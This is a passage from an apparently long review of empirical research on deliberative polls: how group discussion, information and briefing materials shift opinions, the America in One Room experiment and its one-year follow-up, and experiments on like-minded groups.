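Goyal and colleagues looked for causes using *Shaping Our Future*, a 2021 poll run with 38 American colleges and universities. Its 617 participants discussed eight proposals, including a wealth tax and a national popular vote for president. The researchers used OpenAI's language models to rate 6,232 statements on how much each supported the proposal, whether it gave examples or anecdotes, and whether it added anything new. When four people rated 40 statements for support, they all agreed on only 15, and the model came at least as close to their consensus as a typical rater did.

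Groups moved towards the view they heard most in discussion. When statements in one group were on average half a point more supportive of the proposal than in another (on a scale from 0 to 2), its members' support typically rose by 0.8 points more (on a scale from 0 to 10). The link was stronger when speakers gave examples or anecdotes, but raising new points made no detectable difference.

The pattern also held, at about three-quarters of the strength, for members who said nothing about the proposal. This counts against the explanation that people changed their minds while reading the briefing and then said so. Because organisers assigned people to groups at random, it is hard to see why silent members would follow their group's speakers unless those speakers influenced them. The researchers do not claim cause and effect, however, and this poll had no control group.

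Even if the influence is real, it could come from persuasion or conformity, since both would draw people towards the prevailing view in their group. An anecdote can also persuade people without being good evidence. For predicting where reflection leads, it matters more that the same person might have reached a different view in a different group.

### Rankings that fit one line

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested whether deliberation helps people agree on what a dispute is about, using thirteen issues from nine deliberative polls. Their measure, *S*, is the largest share of participants whose rankings fit one shared line. (This *S* has nothing to do with the sign in the polarization formula.)

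Several polls were about electricity in Texas. Participants who learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive may come to see the options as lying on a line from cheap to clean. Some rankings will fit a line by chance. If every possible ranking were equally common, *S* would be two thirds with three options and one third with four.

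*S* rose by an average of 0.101 across the thirteen issues. It rose by 0.141 on the seven issues that had received little public attention and by 0.116 on the three that had received a moderate amount. It did not rise on the three most prominent issues (the Australian republic, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven, Connecticut). The researchers attribute this to people having already argued about these issues enough to know what was at stake.

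Agreement on first choices increased on only four of the thirteen issues. In the poll for Central Power & Light, a Texas utility, 99 of the 146 people who named a first choice beforehand wanted new wind or solar plants. Of the 206 who named one afterwards, 96 wanted energy conservation, 61 wanted new fossil fuel plants, and only 32 wanted wind or solar. First choices had become more spread out, yet *S* rose from 0.389 to 0.519.

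List and colleagues argue against the idea that participants simply copied a way of ranking the options from politicians or experts. They found that *S* rose by 0.147 among participants who knew most about the topic at the end, but by only 0.052 among the others. This counts against simple copying and suggests that learning played a part, but the best-informed participants may also be the ones who had best absorbed the briefing's account of the issue.

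Part of the rise may simply reflect more people having a single favourite, since a person without one can't fit the line under the researchers' definition. In the Central Power & Light poll, the number of people with a favourite grew from 146 to 206. The values of *S* imply that 84 people fitted the line before and 112 afterwards, so the share of those with a favourite who fitted it fell from 58 to 54 per cent. People in that poll may have formed clearer preferences without seeing the issue in a more similar way.

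That can't explain the largest rise, from 57 to 82 per cent by the same calculation, which came in a 2002 poll on whether New Haven and its neighbouring towns should share tax revenue. This case also has experimental support. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues randomly assigned groups to discuss either tax revenue or the airport first. After one session, *S* on the tax question had risen by 0.21 among those who had discussed it and by 0.07 among the others. After the groups switched topics, it rose by 0.21 among those now discussing tax and fell by 0.02 among those who had already done so.

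On the airport issue, *S* rose only from 0.77 to 0.81 over the whole poll, with little sign that the sessions themselves made a difference. In the previous year, the region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport's expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

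## Whether views move in a predictable direction

The pooled results measure movement relative to where each group started, so they can't show whether people in different polls end up with similar kinds of opinions. Groups could polarize and moderate about equally often while still consistently moving towards freer trade or lighter sentences. A consistent direction like this would be the simplest basis for forecasting where longer reflection leads.

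### Coding 65 shifts in opinion

In *Is Deliberation Neutral?*, Gastil, Bacci and Dollinger (2010) examined whether views move in a predictable direction. They collected 65 statements from deliberative polls in the United States, Britain, Australia and Denmark, on subjects from the Iraq war to the monarchy. Support for each statement had changed significantly between the first survey and the last.

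Two or three trained coders then rated each statement on five scales, without knowing what the researchers expected to find. The scales covered liberalism, cosmopolitanism (seeing issues across national borders), sustainability (protecting the welfare of future generations), egalitarianism and collectivism. The researchers called the liberalism scale "Zeitgeist" to keep the coders' own ideas about liberals out of the ratings.

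The researchers scored each statement by the change in the percentage who agreed with it from before deliberation to after, so a statement that went from 36 to 51 per cent scored +15. They then correlated these scores with the coders' ratings. The correlation is positive if cosmopolitan statements tend to gain support and nationalistic ones tend to lose it.

| Value | Agreement between coders (α) | Correlation with change in support |
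|---|---|---|
| Liberalism, as against conservatism | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Cosmopolitanism, as against nationalism | 0.76 | 0.21 |
| Sustainability | 0.91 | −0.13 |
| Egalitarianism, as against hierarchy | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Collectivism, as against individualism | 0.58 | 0.11 |

(α is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.)

Participants moved only slightly towards cosmopolitan, egalitarian and collectivist statements. The correlation between how cosmopolitan a statement was and how much its support changed was 0.21, so cosmopolitanism accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in those changes. Given two statements, the more cosmopolitan one would gain more support, or lose less, roughly 57 times in 100. There was no sign of a general shift to the left or the right.

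Even these small effects are uncertain. Gastil and colleagues tested only for movement in the direction they expected. On a test that allows for movement either way, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as large as the one for cosmopolitanism about 9 times in 100. For collectivism, they report a correlation of 0.11 across 65 statements and a p-value of 0.09, but that correlation has a one-sided p-value of about 0.19, so one of the two reported figures is probably a misprint.

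The pattern was much stronger for empirical claims, such as that more free trade means more jobs. After seeing their first results, the researchers sorted the statements into 25 empirical claims, 19 personal opinions and 21 policy recommendations. Among the empirical claims, the correlation with change was 0.43 for cosmopolitanism and 0.53 for collectivism. Neither the opinions nor the policy recommendations showed comparable correlations. Liberal empirical claims tended to gain support (0.32) and liberal policy recommendations tended to lose it (−0.26), but neither result was statistically significant.

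If this is right, participants mostly changed their beliefs about how the world works, and their values may have stayed the same. The result is tentative, though, because the researchers had not planned this analysis, and it brought the number of correlations they tested to twenty. About one in twenty would pass the usual 5 per cent test by chance, and even the correlation of 0.53 fails a strict correction for that many tests.

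### The statements that didn't change

The main weakness of Gastil and colleagues' study is that it covers only survey questions on which views changed significantly, because Stanford's website listed no others at the time. Suppose that a set of polls asks 200 questions with a cosmopolitan side. Participants move significantly towards that side on 20 questions, away from it on 10, and hardly at all on the other 170. Someone who saw only the 30 significant changes would find that two thirds went in a cosmopolitan direction, and would miss that deliberation usually made little difference to how cosmopolitan participants were.

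The 65 statements also overlap. Twelve are about Britain's or Denmark's relations with the European Union. Eight are about which source of electricity to pursue first, and a participant who switches to one option must abandon another. The statistical tests treat all of these as separate evidence, but a handful of polls could be producing most of the pattern. The cosmopolitan shift might largely reflect what British and Danish participants heard about Europe. The negative figure for sustainability may be partly due to the participants in Texas who dropped wind and solar power as their first choice.

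Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise with a complete set of questions, though the public data from the 21 pooled polls would now allow it. Han, Fishkin and Luskin report in *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change* that statistically significant net change was far more common than not across 22 deliberative polls. That makes it less likely that Gastil and colleagues missed a huge number of unchanged items. But Han and colleagues set out to explain the size of the changes, not their direction, using factors such as the country and the prominence of the issue.

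There is at least one clear counter-example to a collectivist shift: participants in America in One Room moved to the right on economic questions. Levine, in *the “America in One Room” experiment*, adds that the proposals furthest to the left typically lost support among Democrats, and those furthest to the right among Republicans. He worries that putting people together could itself bias them toward moderate options. If so, the direction of change would depend on which proposals the organisers had listed.

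### Simulating an informed public

A second way to look for a common direction is to use ordinary surveys, without any discussion. In the 1990s, the political scientists Larry Bartels, Scott Althaus, and the team of Michael Delli Carpini and Scott Keeter used such surveys to estimate what Americans would think if they were all well informed about politics. They compared well-informed and poorly informed people who were otherwise similar.

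Here is an invented example with 100 people and a proposed tax increase:

| | Poorly informed | Well informed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 45 people, 40% in favour | 15 people, 60% in favour |
| Higher income | 10 people, 50% in favour | 30 people, 40% in favour |

Actual support is 44 per cent. The simulation then works as follows:

1. Researchers give each person a knowledge score, *K*, usually from a short quiz on matters such as which party controls the House of Representatives. Here *K* is 0 or 1. They also record personal characteristics. Here there is only income, *H*, which is 1 for higher incomes and 0 for lower ones.
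2. They fit an equation that predicts support from knowledge and income. For these numbers it is: support = 0.4 + 0.2*K* + 0.1*H* − 0.3*KH*. The last term allows knowledge to have a different effect on richer and poorer people.
3. They set *K* to 1 for everybody and leave income alone. Predicted support becomes 60 per cent among people with lower incomes and 40 per cent among people with higher incomes.
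4. They average the predictions over the whole sample: (60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4) ÷ 100 = 52 per cent.

The model therefore predicts that support would rise by eight points if everyone were well informed. Asking only the 45 people who are already well informed would give 47 per cent, because most of them are rich. Real models include many more characteristics, such as age, education, race, sex, religion and region, and use a curved equation that keeps predictions between 0 and 100 per cent.

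The predictions don't all go in the same direction. In *The Irrational Electorate*, published in The Wilson Quarterly, Bartels describes his study of the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated that with a fully informed electorate, sitting presidents would have done almost five percentage points worse and Democrats almost two points worse.

Althaus found reason to expect a move to the left on economic questions. In *Opinion Polls, Information Effects and Political Equality* (1996), he pointed out that poorly informed people more often answer "no opinion" and otherwise answer more randomly, so well-informed people, who tend to be better off, have more influence on the totals. Polls can therefore overstate how economically conservative the public is. In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), he simulated informed opinion on policy questions from the 1988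 and 1992 national election surveys. Simulated opinion was more progressive than actual opinion on some issues and more conservative on others. In a later book, he put the average gap between the two at 6.5 percentage points, and the gap was quite often large enough to change the apparent majority view.

### What else separates the informed from the uninformed

These simulations may be wrong to assume that a poorly informed person who learned more would come to think like a well-informed person of the same age, income, education and so on. In the example, the 15 well-informed people on lower incomes may have started following politics because they already cared about inequality. In that case, their support for the tax would come from that conviction, and teaching the other 45 which party controls the House would leave those people's support at 40 per cent. If the ten poorly informed richer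 people still changed as the model predicts, total support would be 43 per cent, slightly below where it began, instead of the predicted 52.

Adding more characteristics to the equation helps only if researchers have measured the ones that affect both how much people know and what they want. These could include a taste for argument, trust in institutions and a strong belief in equality. Researchers can test the method by replacing political knowledge with something that should be unrelated to it, such as the number of adults in the household. In a model of the five American presidential elections from 1992 to 2008, using household size in this way significantly improved the fit for three of them. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that knowledge affects what people want.

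According to the blog What People Know (2011), the political scientist Matthew Levendusky also found that general political information has much smaller effects than earlier estimates suggested. Delli Carpini and Keeter are more confident that informed people have a better grasp of their own interests, but a quiz score can't show whether they do.

How far researchers trust the method matters because Ahlstrom-Vij has proposed using it in real decisions. Everyone would still vote, but a statistical model would adjust the result to match its estimate of what voters would have preferred if they had been informed. Unmeasured differences between informed and uninformed people would then affect the election result.

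Deliberative polls avoid this problem because they follow the same people as they learn. The simulations have no moderators, briefing booklets or experts to distort the answer. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied both methods to the same respondents and got broadly similar estimates. Political awareness strongly affected individuals' preferences, but individual changes mostly cancelled out, so the effects on the overall result were modest. A significant minority of issues still showed substantial shifts. Two methods with such different weaknesses are unlikely to go wrong in the same way, so their agreement is some of the better evidence that information itself moves opinion. It doesn't suggest that information moves opinion in the same ideological direction on every issue.

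### Posner's charge

The legal scholar and judge Richard Posner suspected that supporters of deliberation wanted it to move views in a particular direction. In 2004 he attacked a proposal by Fishkin and the law professor Bruce Ackerman for "Deliberation Day", a national holiday two weeks before major elections on which voters would each receive $150 to discuss the issues in groups of 15 and 500. Posner sensed "a power grab by the articulate class". He wrote that many deliberative democrats seemed less interested in democracy than in changing "specific political outcomes", and that they expected to succeed because they were good at arguing.

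His evidence came mostly from their other opinions. They tended to favour strong courts and international organisations, both of which take decisions away from voters, and they rarely named policies they disliked but would accept if deliberation produced them. He exempted Ackerman and Fishkin from this criticism. He also argued that reforms such as the abolition of slavery and votes for women came from campaigners who exploited discontent, rather than from seminar-style debate among voters. If he is right, even a reliable shift in deliberative polls would be a poor guide to how a society's moral views change.

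Marginal Revolution's *Is deliberative democracy a good idea?* (2004) quotes Posner and agrees with him, but for a different reason, that public discussion is likely to make people conform. The pooled results from 21 polls give that worry little support, since members of a group became only slightly more alike. They also count against a simple version of Posner's own charge, since groups did not usually move towards the initial views of their better-educated members. But they don't rule out that participants are swayed by the experts and the people who write the briefing booklets, who are also articulate and have more influence over what participants hear.

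Gastil and colleagues reply to Posner by looking at results, because if organisers had a hidden agenda and it worked, the effect should show up across many events. Their correlation of 0.02 for liberalism is reassuring, but with only 65 statements the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.23 and 0.26, so a moderate bias in either direction is still possible.

Critics on the left have made the same accusation in reverse. In 2010 the economist Dean Baker called a series of public forums on the American budget a "propaganda exercise", citing the discussion materials and a prominent conservative funder. The forums were not deliberative polls, but the case shows that critics on either side can suspect whoever writes the materials of bias.

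Posner's objection also depends partly on what he thinks democracy is for. In a review of his 2003 book, Jacobson and McCormick describe his view as a minimal one, in which elections decide which members of competing elites hold power and the people do not actually rule. On that view, there may be no popular will for a deliberative poll to discover.

### Four possible causes

If the small shifts Gastil and colleagues found are real, better information would explain why they were strongest on empirical claims, which new facts affect most directly. But many of these claims are contestable. For example, "Closer links with EU would make Britain stronger economically" is a prediction, and participants who come to accept it may have learned something true or may have adopted the prevailing opinion among the panel's experts.

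The choice of experts and briefing material therefore explains the same pattern equally well. Organisers try to include competing views, but balance between two political parties doesn't guarantee balance between people who think nationally and people who think globally. An expert on trade or diplomacy may be more cosmopolitan than the average citizen, whichever party the expert supports. In that case, participants' views could change because of the particular information they were given, and they wouldn't necessarily be better informed.

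Another possibility is that the procedure itself favours certain values. Moderators give everyone an equal chance to speak, and participants spend a weekend hearing people unlike themselves discuss what is good for the country. Gastil and colleagues suggest that this could work through priming, in which ideas people have recently heard a lot about come to mind more easily. Equal treatment would prime egalitarian answers, and talk of the common good would prime collectivist ones. Some conservative principles, such as the view that people are to blame for their own misfortunes, may also be awkward to voice in mixed company.

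Fishkin and Luskin call their standards for deliberation "strictly procedural" and point out that the standards don't require anyone to reason from shared philosophical principles. This answers the claim that the rules demand particular conclusions, but rules can still influence conclusions without demanding them. Gastil and colleagues' results are better evidence against such an influence. Personal opinions and policy recommendations should have moved at least as much as empirical claims if the procedure primed values, but they did not. However, with only 19 opinions and 21 recommendations, the study could have detected only a large effect.

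The last possibility is that the direction depends on who agrees to attend. In Manchester, only about 35 per cent of the people interviewed came. *The Civic Summit*, an account of a college deliberative poll in 2009, gives a response rate of 36 per cent for Fishkin's National Issues Convention, held in the United States in 1996. Participants' before-and-after answers show how they changed, so a skewed sample can't create a shift by itself, but it can affect the direction, because people who give up a weekend to talk politics with strangers may be more open to cosmopolitan arguments than those who stay at home. Organisers pay participants partly to attract people who avoid politics, but some still don't come.

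Of the four explanations, information and the choice of materials fit the evidence best, but the existing data can't separate them. This matters for forecasting because if information causes the shift, other well-run discussions should produce a similar one, whereas if the materials cause it, different organisers could shift people the other way. Neblo makes the related point that a change in opinion counts as an improvement only if it came about in the way the theory of deliberation says it should.

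### Telling the causes apart

Researchers would first need to know whether there is a common direction at all. That means coding every question from many polls, including the ones on which nothing changed. Gastil and colleagues also recommend using coders with opposing values, such as a pair of egalitarians and a pair who favour hierarchy, to check that the ratings don't depend on who makes them. If a direction remains, experiments could vary one suspected cause at a time:

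| Suspected cause | What to vary at random | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better information | Whether people receive accurate, balanced facts, with no discussion | Readers shift as much as participants do |
| Experts and briefings | Which of several accurate briefings a group receives, each written by a different political camp | The direction follows the authors |
| Procedure | Whether groups look for the common good or help each member work out their own interests | Only the common-good groups become more collectivist |
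| Who attends | How much organisers pay people to come | People who come only for high pay shift differently |

In the American states that have held a Citizens' Initiative Review, a roughly random panel of voters spends four or five days studying a ballot measure and writes a one-page guide to it. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) pooled experiments on 13 of these reviews, with 10,872 respondents. Some voters read the guide, while others saw the official voter pamphlet or nothing. Readers from most social groups gained about the same amount of knowledge, though ethnic minorities and some income groups gained slightly less. So people can learn from a panel's work without going through the procedure or committing the time. The experiments measured factual knowledge, but the same design could measure whether readers' views moved in a cosmopolitan or collectivist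 direction. Some later experiments replaced the group with a conversation with an AI system and found shifts that partly matched those in a deliberative poll.

*When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization* (2019) describes a statistical method that separates lasting persuasion from random error, and movement along a general left–right scale from movement on the particular topic. A shift on the topic alone could come from new information or a slanted briefing. A shift along the general scale, repeated across unrelated subjects and different organisers, would be much stronger evidence that deliberation itself favours one side.

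## A national experiment with a control group and a one-year follow-up

Unlike the pooled analysis of 21 polls, America in One Room, held in Dallas in September 2019, compared participants with a control group that answered the same questions twice. The researchers also split the results by party and questioned both groups again over the following year, so they could see whether discussion reduced partisan polarization (the distance between the average views of opposing parties' supporters) and whether the effect lasted. Other researchers have since reused the data to judge AI systems.

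### The weekend and the two samples

NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited everyone from its standing panel of American households. The 526 registered voters who came to Dallas stayed from Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, and all but three completed the final survey. They discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy in the same groups of about thirteen throughout. Ninety-minute group discussions alternated with equally long sessions in which experts answered the groups' questions. Groups could also send questions to neutral fact checkers, who replied during the event.

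Before and after the weekend, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The 844 people in the control group rated them at about the same times, without briefing or discussion.

According to Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022), an entry in an online database of public participation projects, NORC randomly assigned panel members to either the control group or a pool of possible participants. But only about 19 per cent of the 2,741 people in that pool who answered the first survey went to Dallas, so the random assignment doesn't make the attendees equivalent to the control group.

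The two groups did differ at the start. Participants were less likely than controls to have ended their education at high school or earlier (by 11 percentage points), to be white (by 8) or to own their home (by 9), and their policy views were slightly more liberal. Comparing how much each group changed removes the effect of differences that stay constant, but it can't correct for participants being easier to persuade than controls. It is somewhat reassuring that, before the event, both groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether people who strongly disagree with them "have good reasons" or are "thinking clearly".

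### Which proposals counted as polarized

Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, classed a proposal as extremely polarized if it met two conditions in the first survey:

1. At least 15 per cent of Democrats and at least 15 per cent of Republicans gave the strongest possible answer, at opposite ends of the scale.
2. Among party members who took a side, most Democrats were on the same side as the Democrats at the extreme, and most Republicans were on the same side as the Republicans at the other extreme.

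Of the 47 proposals, 26 met both conditions. The other 21 included some that nearly everyone liked. After the weekend, for example, 92 per cent of Democrats and 91 per cent of Republicans favoured letting Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, negotiate drug prices. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of these 21, so the main results apply to the more divisive half of the agenda.

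### How the parties moved

By the researchers' count, the parties' average ratings moved closer on 22 of the 26 polarized proposals. On 20 of them the change was statistically significant when compared with the control group, whose views barely changed. These five proposals give an idea of the range:

| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let fewer refugees settle in the US | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
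| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Give every newborn child a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal, with major investment in infrastructure and renewable energy | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

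The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent, while the share of Democrats who opposed this rose from 58 to 75 per cent. Support for the Green New Deal fell in both parties, but more among Republicans, and the gap between the parties grew slightly. The gap also grew on expanding oil and gas production and on taxing capital gains in the same way as wages.

Fishkin and colleagues call depolarization one-sided if one party's average moves towards or past the midpoint and the other's doesn't move significantly towards it. They call it two-sided if the two averages move closer together or end up on the same side of the midpoint. A change can therefore count as two-sided even if the gap grows. If Republicans went from 4 to 5.5 and Democrats from 7 to 9, the gap would grow from 3 to 3.5, but both parties would now be in favour. The trade agreement is on the list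 of 20 because both averages ended up on the same side, although the gap between them did not shrink significantly. The definitions also overlap. In their summary, the researchers report five two-sided cases in total, but in the text they report five among the economic proposals alone.

On 19 of the 26 proposals, the two parties' average positions moved in the same direction, though some of the shifts were tiny. They moved apart on one proposal and towards each other on six, but the shifts were not statistically significant for both parties on any of those six. When the gap narrowed, it was usually because one party moved a long way towards the other, which stayed put or moved further in the same direction. Most of the movement was among Republicans on immigration and among Democrats on several economic proposals.

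This only partly fits Coppock's account of parallel persuasion, under which the gaps would not have narrowed. The limits of the scale may explain some of the narrowing. On the trade agreement, Democrats started at 7.16, so their rating could rise by at most 2.84 points, and it rose by about half of that. Republicans could rise by 5.76 points and rose by only a third of that, which was still a larger increase. On savings bonds for newborns, each party's average rating fell by half, which also halved the gap between them. On the Affordable Care Act, by contrast, Republicans moved substantially and Democrats hardly at all.

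The discussions suggest some reasons for the shifts. Democrats worried about the national debt and about setting one minimum wage for places with very different living costs. Average agreement that Medicare for everyone would raise the debt to "impossible levels" increased from 5.46 to 5.94. On immigration, many participants talked about relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally. The briefing and expert panels presented both sides, but personal stories are harder to balance, and participants may have heard more of them from one side.

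### People who started at the extremes

The party members who had initially given the strongest possible answers moved closer together on all 26 proposals. Republicans who had first rated the refugee proposal at 10, for instance, later rated it 6.49 on average. Fishkin and colleagues had thought these people might be the hardest to move, or might have had the least contact with the other side's arguments.

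Much of this movement would have happened without any discussion, because any group selected for its extreme answers will look more moderate when asked again (regression to the mean). Democrats who had rated the refugee proposal at 0 rose to an average of 0.73, even though Democrats as a whole moved closer to 0. Republicans who had rated the Green New Deal at 0 also became slightly more supportive of it, while Republicans as a whole became less supportive.

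The same effect applied to controls who started at the extremes, and participants who started there moved significantly more than those controls on all 26 proposals. The weekend therefore moderated people with extreme views, but by less than the raw figures suggest. This problem affects the party averages much less, because the researchers grouped people by party and not by their first answers. They chose the 26 proposals partly because opinion on them was initially polarized, so chance may have exaggerated a few of the initial gaps, but hardly by enough to explain falls of one or two points.

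### Feelings towards the other party

Participants also rated their feelings towards each party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Over the weekend, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Both groups still felt cool towards the other party, and their feelings about their own party changed little. In the control group, both ratings of the other party fell by less than a point.

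The researchers explain this with the "contact hypothesis", which the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed in 1954. Allport thought contact between groups reduces prejudice if members meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate and have the support of an institution. The small groups in Dallas met all four conditions, since members had to agree on questions for the experts, and moderators treated everyone's opinion as worth hearing. But participants also learned a lot about policy that weekend, so the experiment can't show how much of the change came from contact.

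Participants with the most extreme policy views warmed the most. Democrats who gave extreme answers to at least 16 of the 26 proposals went from 8 to 24, while those who gave none went from 37 to 40. Republicans with that many extreme answers went from 5 to 29, though there were only ten of them, and those with none went from 33 to 43. Some of this warming must again be regression to the mean. Fishkin and colleagues give this breakdown only for participants, so we can't compare them with similar people in the control group.

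### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed both groups through the 2020 presidential campaign, surveying them in July 2020, shortly before the November election, and after it. Only the July survey repeated the policy questions, so the evidence on policy views stops ten months after the deliberation.

The researchers averaged each person's answers to the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The last column below shows the change that remained in July divided by the change over the weekend. Both changes are the researchers' own figures, which cover only people who answered both surveys.

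| Subject | Before | Just after | Ten months later | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
| Health | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 96% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

Over the weekend, participants moved left on four subjects and right on the economy. By July, the three large shifts had mostly disappeared. On the environment, participants were very slightly to the right of where they began. Health was the exception, but the original shift was small, and a pandemic had begun in the meantime. Participants' new warmth towards the other party had also faded considerably.

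Even the third of the overall shift that remained may not be an effect of the weekend. Participants were 0.09 points to the left of where they started, with a standard error of 0.035. If the control group had also drifted 0.05 points to the left over the same months, the difference of 0.04 would be too small to distinguish from zero. Fishkin and colleagues made this comparison with the real figures and concluded that the long-term effects on policy views "appear to wash out".

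The 0.34-point shift that remained on immigration is about six times its standard error, so sampling error can't account for it. It would disappear in the comparison with the control group only if the controls had also moved left on immigration by July.

### Engagement and voting

The weekend seems to have had a more lasting effect on how involved people were in politics. Participants followed the campaign more closely than controls did, and were more likely to believe that their political opinions were "worth listening to". By the following July, they had also become better at naming the party that controlled each house of Congress. They had not improved at this by the end of the weekend, which suggests that they kept learning on their own. The researchers call these changes a "civic awakening". It was strongest among people with policy scores near the middle, who had been the least engaged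 beforehand.

The two groups also differed in how they planned to vote. In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a lead of 28 points. Biden's lead in the control group was just under 4 points, close to the actual result.

The weekend can't account for all of this gap. Among those who answered in October, the share of Democrats was about 3 percentage points higher among participants than in the control group, and the share of Republicans was about 5 points lower. If everyone had voted with their party, this would have added about 8 points to Biden's lead among participants. Participants were also more liberal on policy from the start. Fishkin and colleagues point out that the differences between the groups stayed about the same from one survey to the next. This shows that uneven dropout didn't cause the voting gap, but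 it doesn't remove the differences that existed at the start.

The researchers' better answer is a statistical model, fitted to the control group, that predicts people's votes from their initial characteristics, including party, policy views and opinions of both candidates. When applied to participants, the model was about right for most of them but underestimated support for Biden among those with scores between 3 and 5, especially women and people without a college degree. This suggests a real effect on moderate, slightly left-leaning voters, though a much smaller one than the raw gap.

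The researchers then estimated how the weekend might have influenced votes. They estimated that the leftward shift in participants' policy views raised the probability of choosing Biden by about 2 percentage points, or about 5 points in the middle group, and that closer attention to the campaign raised the probability of voting at all by about 2.5 points. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor influenced both the vote and the change in views or attention. For example, a participant who was already losing patience with Trump might have moved left in Dallas and voted for Biden for that reason.

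It is odd that a shift in policy views should affect votes a year later when most of the shift had faded by July. Fishkin and colleagues treat the size of the shift as a sign of how deeply someone had engaged with the discussion, and think this engagement lasted. The link to voting for Biden remained when they used people's post-election reports of how they voted instead of their earlier intentions. The evidence on turnout is weaker. In the middle group, participants were 6.4 points more likely than controls to say they would vote, but the difference was not statistically significant.

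### Why did the views revert?

Fishkin and colleagues think participants gradually forgot what they had heard and returned to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter campaign. On this account, the weekend made people's views more considered, and everyday life then undid this. The return of hostility towards the other party fits this explanation well, since political campaigns tend to increase such hostility. The control group's stable opinions also fit well, since they suggest that people's surroundings normally keep their opinions from changing.

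But participants may also not have held their new views very deeply. They filled in the final survey just before leaving, after three days with friendly strangers and persuasive experts, while the latest arguments were still fresh. Because the questionnaire was confidential, they had no need to please the group, but a moving story could still have swayed them briefly. Someone might sincerely rate a proposal at 4 on Sunday, then go back to 7 after thinking it over at home.

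The timing would help tell these explanations apart. If most of the shift disappeared within a week or two, before the campaign became intense, it was probably shallow. If it faded slowly over the winter and spring, participants' surroundings and fading memory are more likely causes. There was no survey between September and July, so either is possible. Researchers could also remind a random half of former participants of the main arguments on both sides before questioning them all again. If the reminder brought back the answers they gave after deliberating, forgetting would be a large part of the explanation.

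Which answer is closer to people's full-consideration attitudes depends on which explanation of the reversion is right. If everyday life weakened a well-founded view, the average of 3.17 on immigration at the end of the weekend may be closer to what participants would think after unlimited reflection than the 4.01 they gave in July, but if the weekend made only a passing impression, the July figure may be closer. The researchers argue that reversion doesn't matter for public consultation, where the aim is to learn what people think while they have the arguments in mind. That is reasonable when a government wants advice on a bill, but less satisfactory when the aim is to learn what views people would settle on, because these participants' views hadn't settled.

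### Later polls and other evidence on persistence

The organisers have since repeated America in One Room online with new samples. In 2021, more than 900 people discussed climate and energy. NORC's *America in One Room* reports that opinions converged much as they had in Dallas, and 70 per cent of participants said they were willing to use less electricity. In 2023, 582 registered voters discussed reforms to American democracy.

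In a webinar after the climate poll, someone asked the organisers whether people return to their old opinions once they are back in their "bubbles". Stanford University's *America in One Room Climate and Energy*, a record of the webinar's questions, gives the reply: "They do what you say to some degree." This agrees with the follow-up to the Dallas poll but doesn't quantify the reversion.

Research on other minipublics is also inconclusive. Van der Does and Jacquet, in *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, reviewed 60 studies from 1999 to 2018 on lasting changes in participants and effects on people who didn't take part. They judged the evidence for most of these effects to be "tentative" because there was so little of it.

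Research on American juries provides better support for a lasting effect on engagement. Fishkin and colleagues cite work by Gastil and others, which found that people who had served on a jury that reached a verdict were more likely to vote afterwards. The increase was larger when the jury had considered more charges. Jurors don't discuss party politics and have to reach a decision together, so the contact with political opponents that participants had in Dallas can't explain this increase.

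## Randomized experiments on what causes the change

The Dallas experiment tested the effect of a whole weekend. Other researchers have varied one part at a time, usually by assigning people at random to different groups or to a different order of events. Random assignment makes the people in each condition alike on average, so any later difference should come from whatever the researchers varied. Some of the best-known studies of group make-up did not use random assignment.

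### Like-minded and mixed groups

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports an experiment with 63 people in Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Liberals became more liberal on all three issues and conservatives became more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart. Views within each group also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, adds that both changes appeared even in anonymous opinions.

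The law of group polarization predicts this result. Regression to the mean can't explain it, since that would make one-sided groups look more moderate. But all the groups were like-minded, so the experiment compares people only with their own earlier answers and can't show whether the same liberals would have moved differently in mixed groups.

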